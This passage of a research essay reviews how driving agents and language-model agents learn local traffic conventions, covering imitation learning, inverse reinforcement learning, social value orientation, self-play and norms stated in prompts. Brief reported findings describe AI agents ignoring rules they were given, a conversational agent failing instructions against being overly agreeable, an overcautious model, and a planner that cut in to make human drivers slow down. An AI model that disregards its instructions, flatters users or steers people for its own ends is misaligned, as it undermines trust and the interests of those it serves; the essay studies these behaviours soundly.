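In Britain, drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to let others know they are there. In the Philippines, by some accounts, the driver who flashes first at a crossroads goes first. If a British visitor there flashes to offer the right of way, the other driver may think the visitor is claiming it, and both wait. A Filipino visitor to Britain who flashes to claim the right of way may be understood as offering it, and then both drivers go, which is much worse because they could collide.

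The meaning of a hand gesture can reverse in the same way. *Communication and Communication Problems Between Autonomous Vehicles and Human Drivers* (Färber, 2016) describes a paddling motion with the palm facing down that means "come here" in Japan and around the Mediterranean but "go away" in Germany and Britain. Färber also writes that drivers in southern Europe merge by accelerating into a gap, perhaps with a honk, and expect others to make room, while drivers in central or northern Europe expect at least eye contact first.

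Färber relies here mostly on expert judgement and travellers' reports rather than counts of real encounters, so it is hard to know how many drivers in each region would agree with him. Local knowledge probably matters most when the flash comes before the car has visibly changed speed, because the car's movement usually shows what the driver means.

### Custom or circumstances?

Many apparent differences in custom may come from differences in road design. In the Munich counts, many drivers stopped for pedestrians at a zebra crossing, but none did at an unmarked spot. Someone comparing a zebra crossing in one country with an unmarked spot in another could easily mistake this difference for a cultural one.

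Traffic speed also affects which gaps people accept. A four-second gap is about 33 metres long at 30 km/h and 56 metres at 50 km/h. People generally accept a gap more readily the longer the car will take to arrive. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that, in some studies, people accept a gap with the same arrival time more readily when the car is faster, presumably because it is further away. Sheykhfard and Haghighi found the opposite in Babol, Iran, where higher speeds made people less likely to accept a gap (study listed in *Wait or cross?*, 2026). A comparison of accepted gaps in two cities with different speeds could therefore be wrong in either direction.

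The same list includes a study of 546 pedestrians in Dhaka, Bangladesh, some of whom crossed by "rolling gap", moving forward as space opened up instead of waiting for the whole road to clear. Pedestrians were more likely to do this in heavy traffic, in larger groups and at intersections without controls. An agent that recorded the behavior only as a Dhaka custom would expect it on a quiet street there but not in a traffic jam elsewhere.

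Enforcement also varies. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of region-specific reasoning about driving, describes what to expect at a crossing without lights in six countries. Pedestrians have priority in all six, but it lists compliance as mixed in China and weak in India, and notes that American drivers vary between cities. These descriptions are meant for testing AI models and are not measurements. Fines may not be the main reason people comply. Pelé and colleagues suggest that pedestrians who wait at a red light with other people fear criticism more than a fine.

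A larger sample doesn't remove these problems. In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) used software to find pedestrians crossing in YouTube dashcam videos, and compared 124 countries and territories. The average time people stood still before crossing ranged from 1.61 seconds in China to 6.44 in Qatar. Bangladesh and the Netherlands had almost equal averages, 3.42 and 3.40 seconds, despite very different roads, so similar averages needn't mean similar behaviour.

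The footage ranged from 708 hours for the United States to 39 minutes for Niger, and the software sometimes counted a turn of the camera as a person crossing. It measured walking speed at 0.88 metres per second in Japan and 1.10 in Germany, but in the virtual street the Tokyo participants walked slightly faster than those in Saarbrücken. Since the two methods give opposite results for which country's pedestrians walk faster, the national rankings don't deserve much trust.

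### Why national averages predict one encounter poorly

A small difference between two cities' averages does little to predict what the next pedestrian will do. On the virtual street, the middle half of accepted gaps spanned 3 seconds in Saarbrücken and 2 seconds in Tokyo. If both sets of gaps were roughly bell-shaped, with averages 0.2 seconds apart, a random crossing in Tokyo would involve a longer gap than a random crossing in Saarbrücken only about 53% of the time. A difference of 0.4 seconds would raise this to 56%.

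The situation on the street can matter more than the country. In some trials, virtual pedestrians crossed alongside the participant. When their leader took a risky four-second gap, the median gap accepted in Saarbrücken fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5. In Tokyo the median stayed the same, but the lower quartile fell by a second. The time of day may matter too. In the dashcam videos, people in Brazil hesitated 3.31 seconds longer at night than by day, although some of that difference may be measurement error.

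The gap between speakers also varies within a country. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* found that the median gap in American telephone calls was 130 milliseconds when two men were talking and 30 milliseconds when two women were. That 100-millisecond difference is a third of the range of medians across the ten languages (0 to 300 milliseconds).

Knowing whether someone at a red light is in Strasbourg or Nagoya helps a great deal to predict what they will do. A local average is useful when the differences between places are large compared with the differences between people in each place, and an agent has to work out whether that is true of each custom.

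### What an agent has to represent

An agent therefore needs a model with some parts that stay the same everywhere, some that change with the place, and some that change with the person. For a pedestrian facing a gap of *g* seconds, a simple version is:

probability of crossing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*g* − *t* − *u*)))

Here *t* is the typical threshold in that place, *u* is how much longer a gap this person wants than is typical, and *b* is how sharply the probability rises as the gap lengthens. The overall shape is shared because people are generally more willing to cross when the gap is longer.

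If *b* is 2 and both *t* and *g* are 6 seconds, a typical person crosses half the time. The probability falls to 40% in a place where *t* is 0.2 seconds longer, and to 5% for someone in the original place who wants 1.5 seconds more than usual. The agent can't know *u* in advance, but it can infer something about it from whether the person steps off the kerb or stands back.

An agent should treat opposite conventions as separate possibilities. At a green light in an unfamiliar American city, it should consider both that the first left-turning car will wait and that the car will go, and revise the probability of each as it watches. The agent should likewise interpret a signal according to both the place and how the car is moving. The relevant place can be smaller than a country. The Pittsburgh left is specific to one metropolitan area, and some customs may be specific to a single junction.

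## Can an agent learn a convention from records of human behaviour?

To guess what an oncoming driver will do, an agent needs some idea of what local drivers usually do, and recordings of traffic are an obvious first source. Engineers can use the recordings to train an agent to copy what people did, to infer what people wanted, or to guide agents that otherwise learn by practising with one another. The basic methods all date from before 2022, and the large driving models of 2025 and 2026 mostly combine them.

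### Copying what people did

In imitation learning, the data are pairs of an observation *o* (on the hill street, the slope, the distances and the speeds) and the action *a* that a person took. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts it to minimise the loss

L = −Σ log π(*a* | *o*),

summed over all the pairs. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave the action only 0.1, the pair adds 2.3. Nothing in the loss refers to crashes, delays or what other drivers expect, so the policy learns only how often people take each action in each situation, including any illegal or unfair habits they have.

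That is enough to learn uphill-first if all the records come from one town. But if half come from an uphill-first town and half from a downhill-first town, and nothing in *o* identifies the town, then half the climbing drivers and half the descending drivers in the data go. The policy with the lowest loss therefore goes half the time, whatever the slope. With the payoffs from the hill street, this policy averages −1.75 against locals in either town, while always yielding would average 0.5. Adding the town to *o* solves the problem, but the engineers must first know that the town matters.

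A policy can also fail even when the records are consistent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that once a learner makes a mistake, it may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations, so its errors compound. Human drivers usually pull in well before the gap, so the records don't show how to recover when a policy brakes slightly late and ends up half a car too far forward.

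Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each time. If it recovered from every error immediately, it would make an average of 0.1 bad decisions in a ten-second encounter. If it never recovered, because everything after the first error was unfamiliar, the average would be 4.9. In a 20-second encounter it would be 18.8, nearly four times as many, because the first error is more likely to occur and more decisions can follow it.

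Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the engineers add these answers to the training data and retrain the learner. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version of this procedure. For a local convention, the expert has to be a local and judge scenes where the other driver was already reacting to the learner's odd behaviour.

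### Inferring what people wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of records to find a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. The best-known application to priority is *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). Most earlier self-driving cars predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues wanted a car that considered how its own movements would change what the other driver did.

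*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes how to learn drivers' rewards from recorded behaviour. The researchers record people in a driving simulator and assume that each driver's reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars. To allow for mistakes, they make the probability of an action proportional to e^*R*, where *R* is its reward. They then find the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. If 90% of descending drivers yield and 10% go, for instance, the reward for yielding must be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for going.

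The car then plans as the leader in a leader–follower game. For each sequence of movements it could make, it predicts the person's best response under the learned weights, and it chooses the sequence that earns it the highest reward given that response. It carries out the first step, then plans again.

In simulation, the car merged in front of people to make them slow down. When its goal was to get the other driver to cross a junction first, it backed up slightly, though nobody had programmed this as a signal. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, explains in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* that the model came from highway driving, where people often speed up when they have more space. At a four-way stop, the car could create space by reversing, which also made a collision less likely than staying still. In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate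 with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimated a driver's weights during the encounter. It would inch forward to see whether it could go, much as human drivers do.

Reversing makes physical room, so it can work even if the other driver has never seen a car do it. But the planner couldn't have invented a wave, because a wave changes none of the distances or speeds in the model. For the same reason, it couldn't learn the uphill-first convention unless someone had included slope as a feature.

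Even with the right features, different motives can explain the same choice. Those 2.2 units could come from fear of a crash, from the trouble of reversing or from not wanting to be honked at. To separate these motives, a researcher needs records of situations where they would lead to different choices, such as meetings where the other car is too slow to be dangerous. The leader–follower assumption is also risky if both cars use it, because each would expect the other to respond to its plan, like two drivers on the hill street who both commit to going.

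### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

Some drivers make room for a merging car and others in the same position don't. *Social value orientation*, or SVO, is an angle φ that states how much weight someone gives another's payoff relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took it from psychology and gave each driver the utility

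cos(φ) × own payoff + sin(φ) × other's payoff.

A driver on a motorway sees a car trying to merge in front of her. If she makes room, she gets 2 and the merging driver gets 3. If she closes the gap, she gets 3 and the merging driver gets 0. Her utilities at four angles are as follows.

| Her SVO | Make room | Close the gap | She chooses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | −0.71 | 2.12 | close the gap |
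| 0° (egoistic) | 2.00 | 3.00 | close the gap |
| 45° (prosocial) | 3.54 | 2.12 | make room |
| 90° (altruistic) | 3.00 | 0.00 | make room |

She is indifferent when 2 cos φ + 3 sin φ = 3 cos φ, so tan φ = 1/3 and φ is about 18°. An agent that sees her slow down can infer that her angle is probably above 18° and that the gap will stay open.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated each driver's angle from whole trajectories. They learned the payoffs from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning, predicted a driver's path for each of many candidate angles, and gave more weight to the angles whose predictions came closest to the path the driver took. They tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, against a baseline model that treated other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers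 reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. The reduction was 18% with the best fixed angle for each merge, and 25% when the model updated the angle during the merge. A 25% reduction in squared error means that the typical error in distance fell by only about 13%.

In one merge, the driver in the main lane seemed egoistic after two seconds and left too little room for the other car. By five seconds she had dropped back and seemed more prosocial. Once the other car was in, she closed the gap and seemed egoistic again. Her character presumably hadn't changed twice in a few seconds, so the angle is better understood as a summary of what a driver is doing at the moment. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than those already in the lane, probably in part because their own lane was ending.

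An agent that estimates SVO can also mistake a custom for kindness. Suppose that local drivers expect people to make room, and that a driver who closes the gap gets honked at, which reduces her reward by 1.5. Closing the gap is then worth only 1.5 to her, and she makes room even if her SVO is 0°. An agent that left out the honk would estimate her SVO at above 18° and expect her to be generous in situations that the custom doesn't cover. It might likewise infer that everyone who allows a Pittsburgh left is altruistic.

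Schwarting and colleagues tested only the predictions on the recorded merges. They tested the car's own driving in simulation, where it let two egoistic cars pass and turned left in front of an altruistic one that had slowed.

### Practising with copies

Self-play needs no records. It works very well in chess, where a strategy that no opponent can exploit is good against everyone. On the hill street, though, copies of the agent can settle on either convention.

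Early in training, the agents behave more or less at random. If a share *q* of their behaviour fits uphill-first and the rest fits downhill-first, following uphill-first earns 1.5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) and following downhill-first earns 1.5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*. Uphill-first earns more whenever *q* is above one half, so training strengthens whichever convention is, by chance, more common at first.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but badly when placed with nine agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

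Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small amount of imitation. Each agent still learned from its rewards, but its objective also included λ Σ log π(*a* | *o*), summed over a few observed actions from the group it would join, where λ sets how much the observations count. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for the agents to learn to drive on the same side of the road as the group. Imitation alone failed with the same 20 because they contain too little information to teach an agent to drive. An agent that also practises can learn to drive from its rewards, and needs the observations only to choose between the two conventions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes this as enlarging the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. On the hill street, a few observations of climbing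 drivers going first would raise *q* above one half.

Observations can lead agents to a convention that self-play would hardly ever find. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag at the same moment and get 5 each. Without observations, they never learned to hunt together, because going for the stag isn't worthwhile while the other agent is still wandering about. With observations of successful hunters, they often learned to. The Pittsburgh left may be similar, since holding back for a turning car helps nobody until turning drivers expect it.

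However, these observations came from other trained agents, not from people. The method also assumes the group already follows a stable convention. If only some drivers follow a custom, 20 observations could easily give the wrong impression.

The work closest to the hill street is by Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges*, Killing says that they were dealing with "the unwritten rules of the road". Two simulated cars meet on a street narrowed by parked cars, and each can carry on, pull over or stop. When they are within 80 metres of each other, each gets a reward proportional to

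(1 − *c*) × own speed + *c* × other car's speed.

The cooperativeness *c* ranges from 0 to 0.5, which corresponds to an SVO of 0° to 45°. Each car is given its own *c* but not the other's. Training also rewards getting through and penalises collisions and standoffs.

A car with *c* = 0.3 (an SVO of about 23°) got through 99.5% of the time across the whole range of partners. Two hand-written rules succeeded 89% and 96% of the time, and failed mostly when both cars had the same options. The learned policies could break such ties, probably by reacting to small details of how the other car moved.

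The cars did equally well with policies from separate training runs, unlike the agents in the traffic game. This is probably because the simulation let cars pull over only to the right, so the runs couldn't settle on different sides. The cars also made a new decision every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which gave them time to adjust to each other. They seem to have learned to negotiate rather than to follow a fixed rule about who goes first. Killing and colleagues didn't test them with human drivers, who might expect such a rule. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports a narrow-lane test with a real car.

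### What driving models do now

Imitation is still the most common approach, according to the survey of earlier work in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Many models now break recorded movements into tokens and predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. Some are then trained further with reinforcement learning. By contrast, GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system, learned by self-play without any human driving data, but it needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally.

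Others combine imitation with self-play. In *SPACeR* (2025), a large model of human driving supplies a reward for human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues use much less human data. They first train a small imitation policy on as little as 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public dataset, then freeze it. A new policy learns by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It also receives a penalty that grows as its action probabilities move away from those of the frozen policy. This is essentially Lerer and Peysakhovich's idea, applied over about 60 years of simulated driving.

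The table compares results on 10,000 new scenes. In the replay test, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. SMART is an imitation model that predicts tokens.

| Training | Human data | Collisions the car caused in replays (%) | Collisions among copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 6.1 |
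| Self-play | none | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The human data also made the cars drive more patiently. They kept longer distances, yielded more at intersections and took 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play. SMART scored higher on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, but this closer resemblance didn't make it safer.

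It isn't clear that practising with copies of itself (self-play) is the best way to prepare a car for people. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars against replayed traffic, the cars caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replays, although they did worse with one another. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic. But a replayed driver never waves, hesitates or gives way in response to the car, so good results in replays are weak evidence that a car can negotiate at a narrow gap.

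Thirty minutes, or about 200 of the dataset's nine-second scenes, is also too short to cover rare customs. If a custom appears in one scene in 1,000, a random sample of this size has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. To teach a car the Pittsburgh left, engineers would probably have to pick out recordings of junctions where drivers do it.

### What the records leave out

A record shows what a driver did but not what else she considered. A driver who waited at the gap may have decided against going, or may not have noticed that she could go. Suppose 90% of drivers yield. If all the drivers considered going, yielding is worth 2.2 units more to them than going, as above. If half the drivers never considered it, only 80% of those who made a choice yielded, and the difference falls to ln 4, or 1.4 units. An agent that used the higher figure would be too confident that an alert driver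 will let it through.

Records also contain few of the sanctions that help keep a norm in place, because there is seldom anything to punish when nearly everyone complies. Most driving policies also receive no sound, so they can't detect a sanction such as a honk. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies, for example, receive only the car's own state, nearby road users and the shape of the road.

An imitation policy can copy people's compliance with a norm without any information about the sanctions for breaking it. Leaving out the sanctions matters more when an agent learns from a reward, because it has no reason to comply if breaking the norm doesn't reduce its reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. The cars lost reward for collisions and running red lights,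 but not for failing to give way at the lines that mark yield and stop signs.

The team then set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind such a line would collide if neither slowed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what the signs require. Hiding the lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who had priority. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time.

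Sisask and colleagues didn't train a second set of cars with a penalty for comparison, so this isn't a clean test of sanctions. A penalty would also be hard to add. They write that they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line, and they suggest combining self-play with human data instead.

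## Does it help to state the norms to the agent outright?

The self-play cars in Tartu learned to avoid one another but did not learn who had priority. An obvious remedy is to give the agent the norm explicitly, either in a language model's prompt or as a term in the agent's reward. In the most detailed test so far, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University drew three principles from people's play in a crossing game and put them into prompts (*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*).

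### The crossing game

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross at right angles. Players can speed up or slow down but can't steer. A game lasts about six seconds. The vehicle has twice as far to go and moves twice as fast, so from a balanced start, the two will collide if neither player touches their keys.

Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. In a collision, the vehicle's player scores −100 and the pedestrian's player −150, for a total of −250. If the vehicle accelerates for one second and crosses first while the pedestrian holds a steady speed, they score 83 and 50, for a total of 133. These scores make it a Chicken game, like the hill street.

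The researchers recruited 96 adults in groups of three. In each round, two of the three played each other and the third played a programmed opponent. Nobody knew whether they were facing a person or the program. This produced 3,456 games between people.

### Three principles and how to measure them

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the smooth ones from the collisions.

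In smooth games it was clear early on who would go first, which the researchers call *outcome predictability*. They trained a small neural network to look at the last second of play and give a probability *p* to each of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision. The uncertainty of this forecast is its entropy,

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose the forecast is 45% pedestrian first, 45% vehicle first and 10% collision. The entropy is 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.10 × 3.32, or about 1.37 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes. If the vehicle then accelerates and the forecast changes to 90% vehicle first, 8% pedestrian first and 2% collision, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits.

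The researchers added up the entropy over each game and found that good games usually stayed below a total of 5.27. At a constant 1.37 bits, a game would exceed that total in just under four seconds. In the prompt, they told the agent to treat a higher total as a deadlock and act decisively to break it. Low entropy isn't good in itself, though, since a forecast with a 98% chance of collision also has very low entropy.

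*Value alignment* means that one player presses ahead while the other holds back. Yang and colleagues computed each player's social value orientation (SVO) angle from movement, so a player who is slow compared with the other counts as more altruistic. In good games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower sum means both players are pushing ahead, and a higher sum means both are holding back.

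This measure reflects speed more than values. In the formula, the distances the players have covered cancel out when the two angles are added, so the sum is 90° whenever the players' current speeds, scaled for their roles, average to the human mean. Two players who both keep to the mean speed would count as perfectly complementary even if they were about to collide.

*Advantage awareness* means that the better-placed party goes first. Players who started closer or faster usually went first. When the start was even, the vehicle went first more often, which the researchers attributed to its smaller penalty for a collision. They prompted agents with a head start to accelerate and agents without one to hold their speed. Later in the game, they encouraged vehicles to be assertive and pedestrians to yield.

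### What the agents did with the principles

Language models respond too slowly to play this game live. The researchers therefore took 6,924 moments from the recorded games and let a model control one player for two seconds while the other followed the recording. The scores were the neural network's forecasts of the chance of a collision and the chance that the model's player would go first.

They tested small, fast models from five developers under four prompts. One prompt only described the game, one told the model to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own, one gave the model a risk-averse personality, and one stated the three principles. The prediction approach came from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-4 had coordinated poorly with a partner who alternated between two options.

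Given only the description, three of the five models had a higher collision risk than people, even though they went first no more often. Predicting the opponent's move barely helped. Risk aversion reduced collisions, but the models went first much less often than people did. Given the principles, the same three models had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. GPT-5.4-Mini was too cautious under every prompt, but least cautious when given the principles.

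For the live test, the researchers trained a small network to copy DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions under each prompt. These *distilled* policies were fast enough to play 24 new people, who each played 72 games. The researchers told them that the pairing worked as in the first experiment, but every opponent was a distilled policy, which nobody suspected. The table shows the average combined score of the two players. The figure for two people comes from the participants' published scores, and the others follow from the ratios Yang and colleagues report.

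| Who played | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Person and agent with description only | about 30 |
| Person and agent told to predict first | about 79 |
| Two people | 83 |
| Person and risk-averse agent | about 106 |
| Person and agent with the principles | about 119 |

The agent with the principles thus reached nearly four times the baseline and 43% more than two people did. Its human partners averaged 68 points, compared with about 51 for the agent and 41 for people playing each other.

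### How much of this is due to the norms?

The risk-averse agent, which was not given the three principles, also outscored pairs of people, by about 28%. Adding the principles raised the score another 12%. So most of the lead over people probably comes from avoiding collisions, which this scoring rule penalizes heavily. A collision lowers a pair's score by about 380 points compared with a smooth game, so preventing one collision in every ten games would raise the average by 38 points, slightly more than the difference between two people and the best agent. The lead would probably shrink if the penalty were milder.

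The human baseline is also lower than it might have been, because Yang and colleagues paid participants by the rank of their total scores. Players therefore had no financial reason to care about the combined score, and some reason to keep others' scores down.

The four prompts differed in more than the norms. Only the agent with the principles received running figures for entropy and SVO, while the others received only positions, speeds and arrival times. The network that produced the entropy figures also scored the replay test, which could favour an agent that acts on them. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same figures. But the figures can't explain everything, because advantage awareness doesn't depend on either of them, and adding it alone reduced the collision risk.

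Yang and colleagues also trained four policies on people's recorded decisions. In matches among all the policies, none of these four did as well as the one with the principles. The policy trained only on the best games did worse than the other three, presumably because its training data showed no one recovering from a bad start. The researchers conclude that a policy can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitation.

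That conclusion is too strong, because the winning policy also learned by imitation. It had the same kind of network and training as the policies that copied people, but it copied a language model that was following the principles. The policy itself had no access to the prompt or the entropy figures. The result shows that the model's decisions were better to copy than people's average decisions.

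The principles also worked as rewards in reinforcement learning. An agent trained with them had a predicted collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for one trained on the task score alone. But the first agent's reward also included a bonus for the two players' joint welfare and twice the penalty for collision risk, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles either.

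### Why identical copies need an asymmetry

In the replay test, advantage awareness reduced the collision risk less than the other two principles did. But when each policy played a copy of itself, the policies without advantage awareness consistently scored lower.

The wording of the prompt suggests why. Value alignment tells the agent to slow down if both players are too aggressive late in the game, and to accelerate if both are too accommodating. Two copies of the agent get the same instruction, so both slow down or both accelerate. Advantage awareness gives them different instructions because one is closer or is the vehicle. This difference serves the same purpose as the slope on the hill street. In the replays, the recorded person had already taken a role, so the agent only had to adapt to it.

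Uphill-first and downhill-first conventions both make the outcome predictable, and both have one driver press ahead while the other holds back. An agent therefore can't use outcome predictability or value alignment to work out which convention a town follows. Advantage awareness does settle who goes first, but its rule that the vehicle should be assertive and the pedestrian should yield comes from the penalties in this game. That rule would be wrong at the Munich zebra crossing, where most drivers slowed for pedestrians.

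Yang and colleagues did not compare locales, so their study can't show which of the principles are universal. A useful next step would be to run the same game with groups who have learned opposite conventions to see whether one prompt works for both.

### When stating the norm is the only difference

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether stating the norms helps. A newcomer enters a simulated café, bank or similar place and must complete an errand without breaking a hidden local rule. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer can't know them in advance. Sixteen concern the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag that starts to the left of the counter. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see.

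GPT-5.6 Sol could follow an arbitrary rule fairly easily when told it, but had trouble inferring it from practice. After 200 steps of practice, it completed 44.0% of new errands without a violation, compared with 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. For the queueing rules alone, the figures were 20.8% and 91.7%. Claude Opus 5, the best model at inferring the rules, completed 55.3% overall.

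Models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, and gave up the belief only after being penalised itself. A self-driving car that learned only from its own violations would have to cut people off before it learned the local convention.

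Someone has to know a norm to state it, and some norms are hard to put into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. Researchers can sometimes measure what people can't explain, as they did with the pauses between speakers.

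### Inferring explicit rules from behaviour

An agent can also infer written rules from what it sees. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave a learner a list of 68 possible rules and let it work out which ones the other agents were following.

The learner assumes that everyone pursues their own goals within a shared set of rules. For each rule on the list, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if they planned sensibly while obeying that rule, then updates its belief by Bayes' theorem. Passing up an easy gain is strong evidence of a rule against taking it, because self-interest doesn't explain the choice. Once the learner is confident enough in a rule, it obeys the rule too.

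Suppose the agent initially gives a 5% chance to the rule that descending drivers wait on the hill street. If the rule holds, they wait 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, 50%. Each driver who waits multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. After ten in a row have waited, the agent is more than 95% sure of the rule. A descending driver who doesn't wait divides the odds by ten, which cancels the effect of between three and four drivers who waited.

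Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. The learner picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits from rewards needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the active rules on average.

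But only 32% of the rules it accepted were among the five. Some of the extra ones were looser or stricter versions of real rules. Others described things that never happened. For instance, the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. An agent on the hill street might similarly conclude that reversing is forbidden because it had never seen anyone need to reverse.

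The learner also missed a real rule, that farmers must pay the agent who cleans the river. Paying meant running after the cleaner, so farmers often failed to do it, and after 300 steps the learner's confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4. It couldn't tell a duty that agents often fail to carry out from no duty at all. Three learners with no experienced agents to copy developed a shared set of norms, but many of the rules served no purpose.

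### Correction, inspection and unforeseen cases

Written rules are easier to inspect than a trained policy, whether a person wrote them or an agent inferred them. An engineer who read the learner's list could strike out the rule about the dirty river, but couldn't find the equivalent mistake in an imitation policy by reading its weights. Distillation loses this advantage, because the policies that played people in the Tsinghua study contain no readable norms. To correct such a policy, the researchers would have to change the prompt, collect new decisions from the language model and retrain the small network.

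If the agent still works from its written rules, a correction can change just one of them. *MAC* (2026) describes a system in which one component revises rules one at a time, using examples of the errors each rule caused and a record of earlier revisions that didn't help.

An agent may still ignore a rule it has been given. *TellOnce* (2026) found that coding agents met 31.6% of users' preferences with no written rules and 55.0% with the full list. Adding automatic checks while the agent worked raised this to 70.1%. A car could similarly test each planned movement against the local rule before carrying it out, provided someone can write a test for the rule. Sisask and colleagues hadn't yet found a general test for yielding at a line.

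The wording of a norm also matters. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent against its own instructions. The agent kept to a two-sentence limit on replies 72% of the time, but it didn't follow instructions about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. An instruction that names a specific action, such as "If you are descending, stop behind the last parked car", is therefore probably better than "be considerate on hills".

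However, precise rules are more likely to leave some situations uncovered. A rule about parked cars doesn't cover a fallen tree, and two rules can conflict, as when the car coming downhill is closer to the gap. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for such problems in the written principles that AI companies use to guide their models. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. Three models that judged whether replies complied with OpenAI's principles agreed only moderately with one another. The Tsinghua prompt leaves the same kind of conflict open, since it requires the agent to balance three principles without specifying which should prevail.

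Learned norms also have gaps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could only learn rules on its list of 68, and an imitation policy has little to guide it when a scene is unlike its records. An engineer can at least read a written rule and see what it leaves out. If the rule includes its reason, for example that a car going uphill has more trouble starting again after a stop, a language model may be able to extend it sensibly to a case that nobody foresaw.

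Even a complete and correct rule helps only if the other party follows it too. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) taught 1,348 people one of three ways to share a virtual car park, then paired them up. When partners had learned different norms and had little chance to talk, they tended to simplify the norms or lose them. Some pairs stopped taking turns, so one person always got the better space. Pairs who could stop halfway through and agree on a new plan preserved the more complex norms much better. Two drivers at a gap have no time to agree on a plan, so an agent with a stated norm still has to watch whether the other driver is following the same one.

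## How can an agent adapt when it arrives in a new place?

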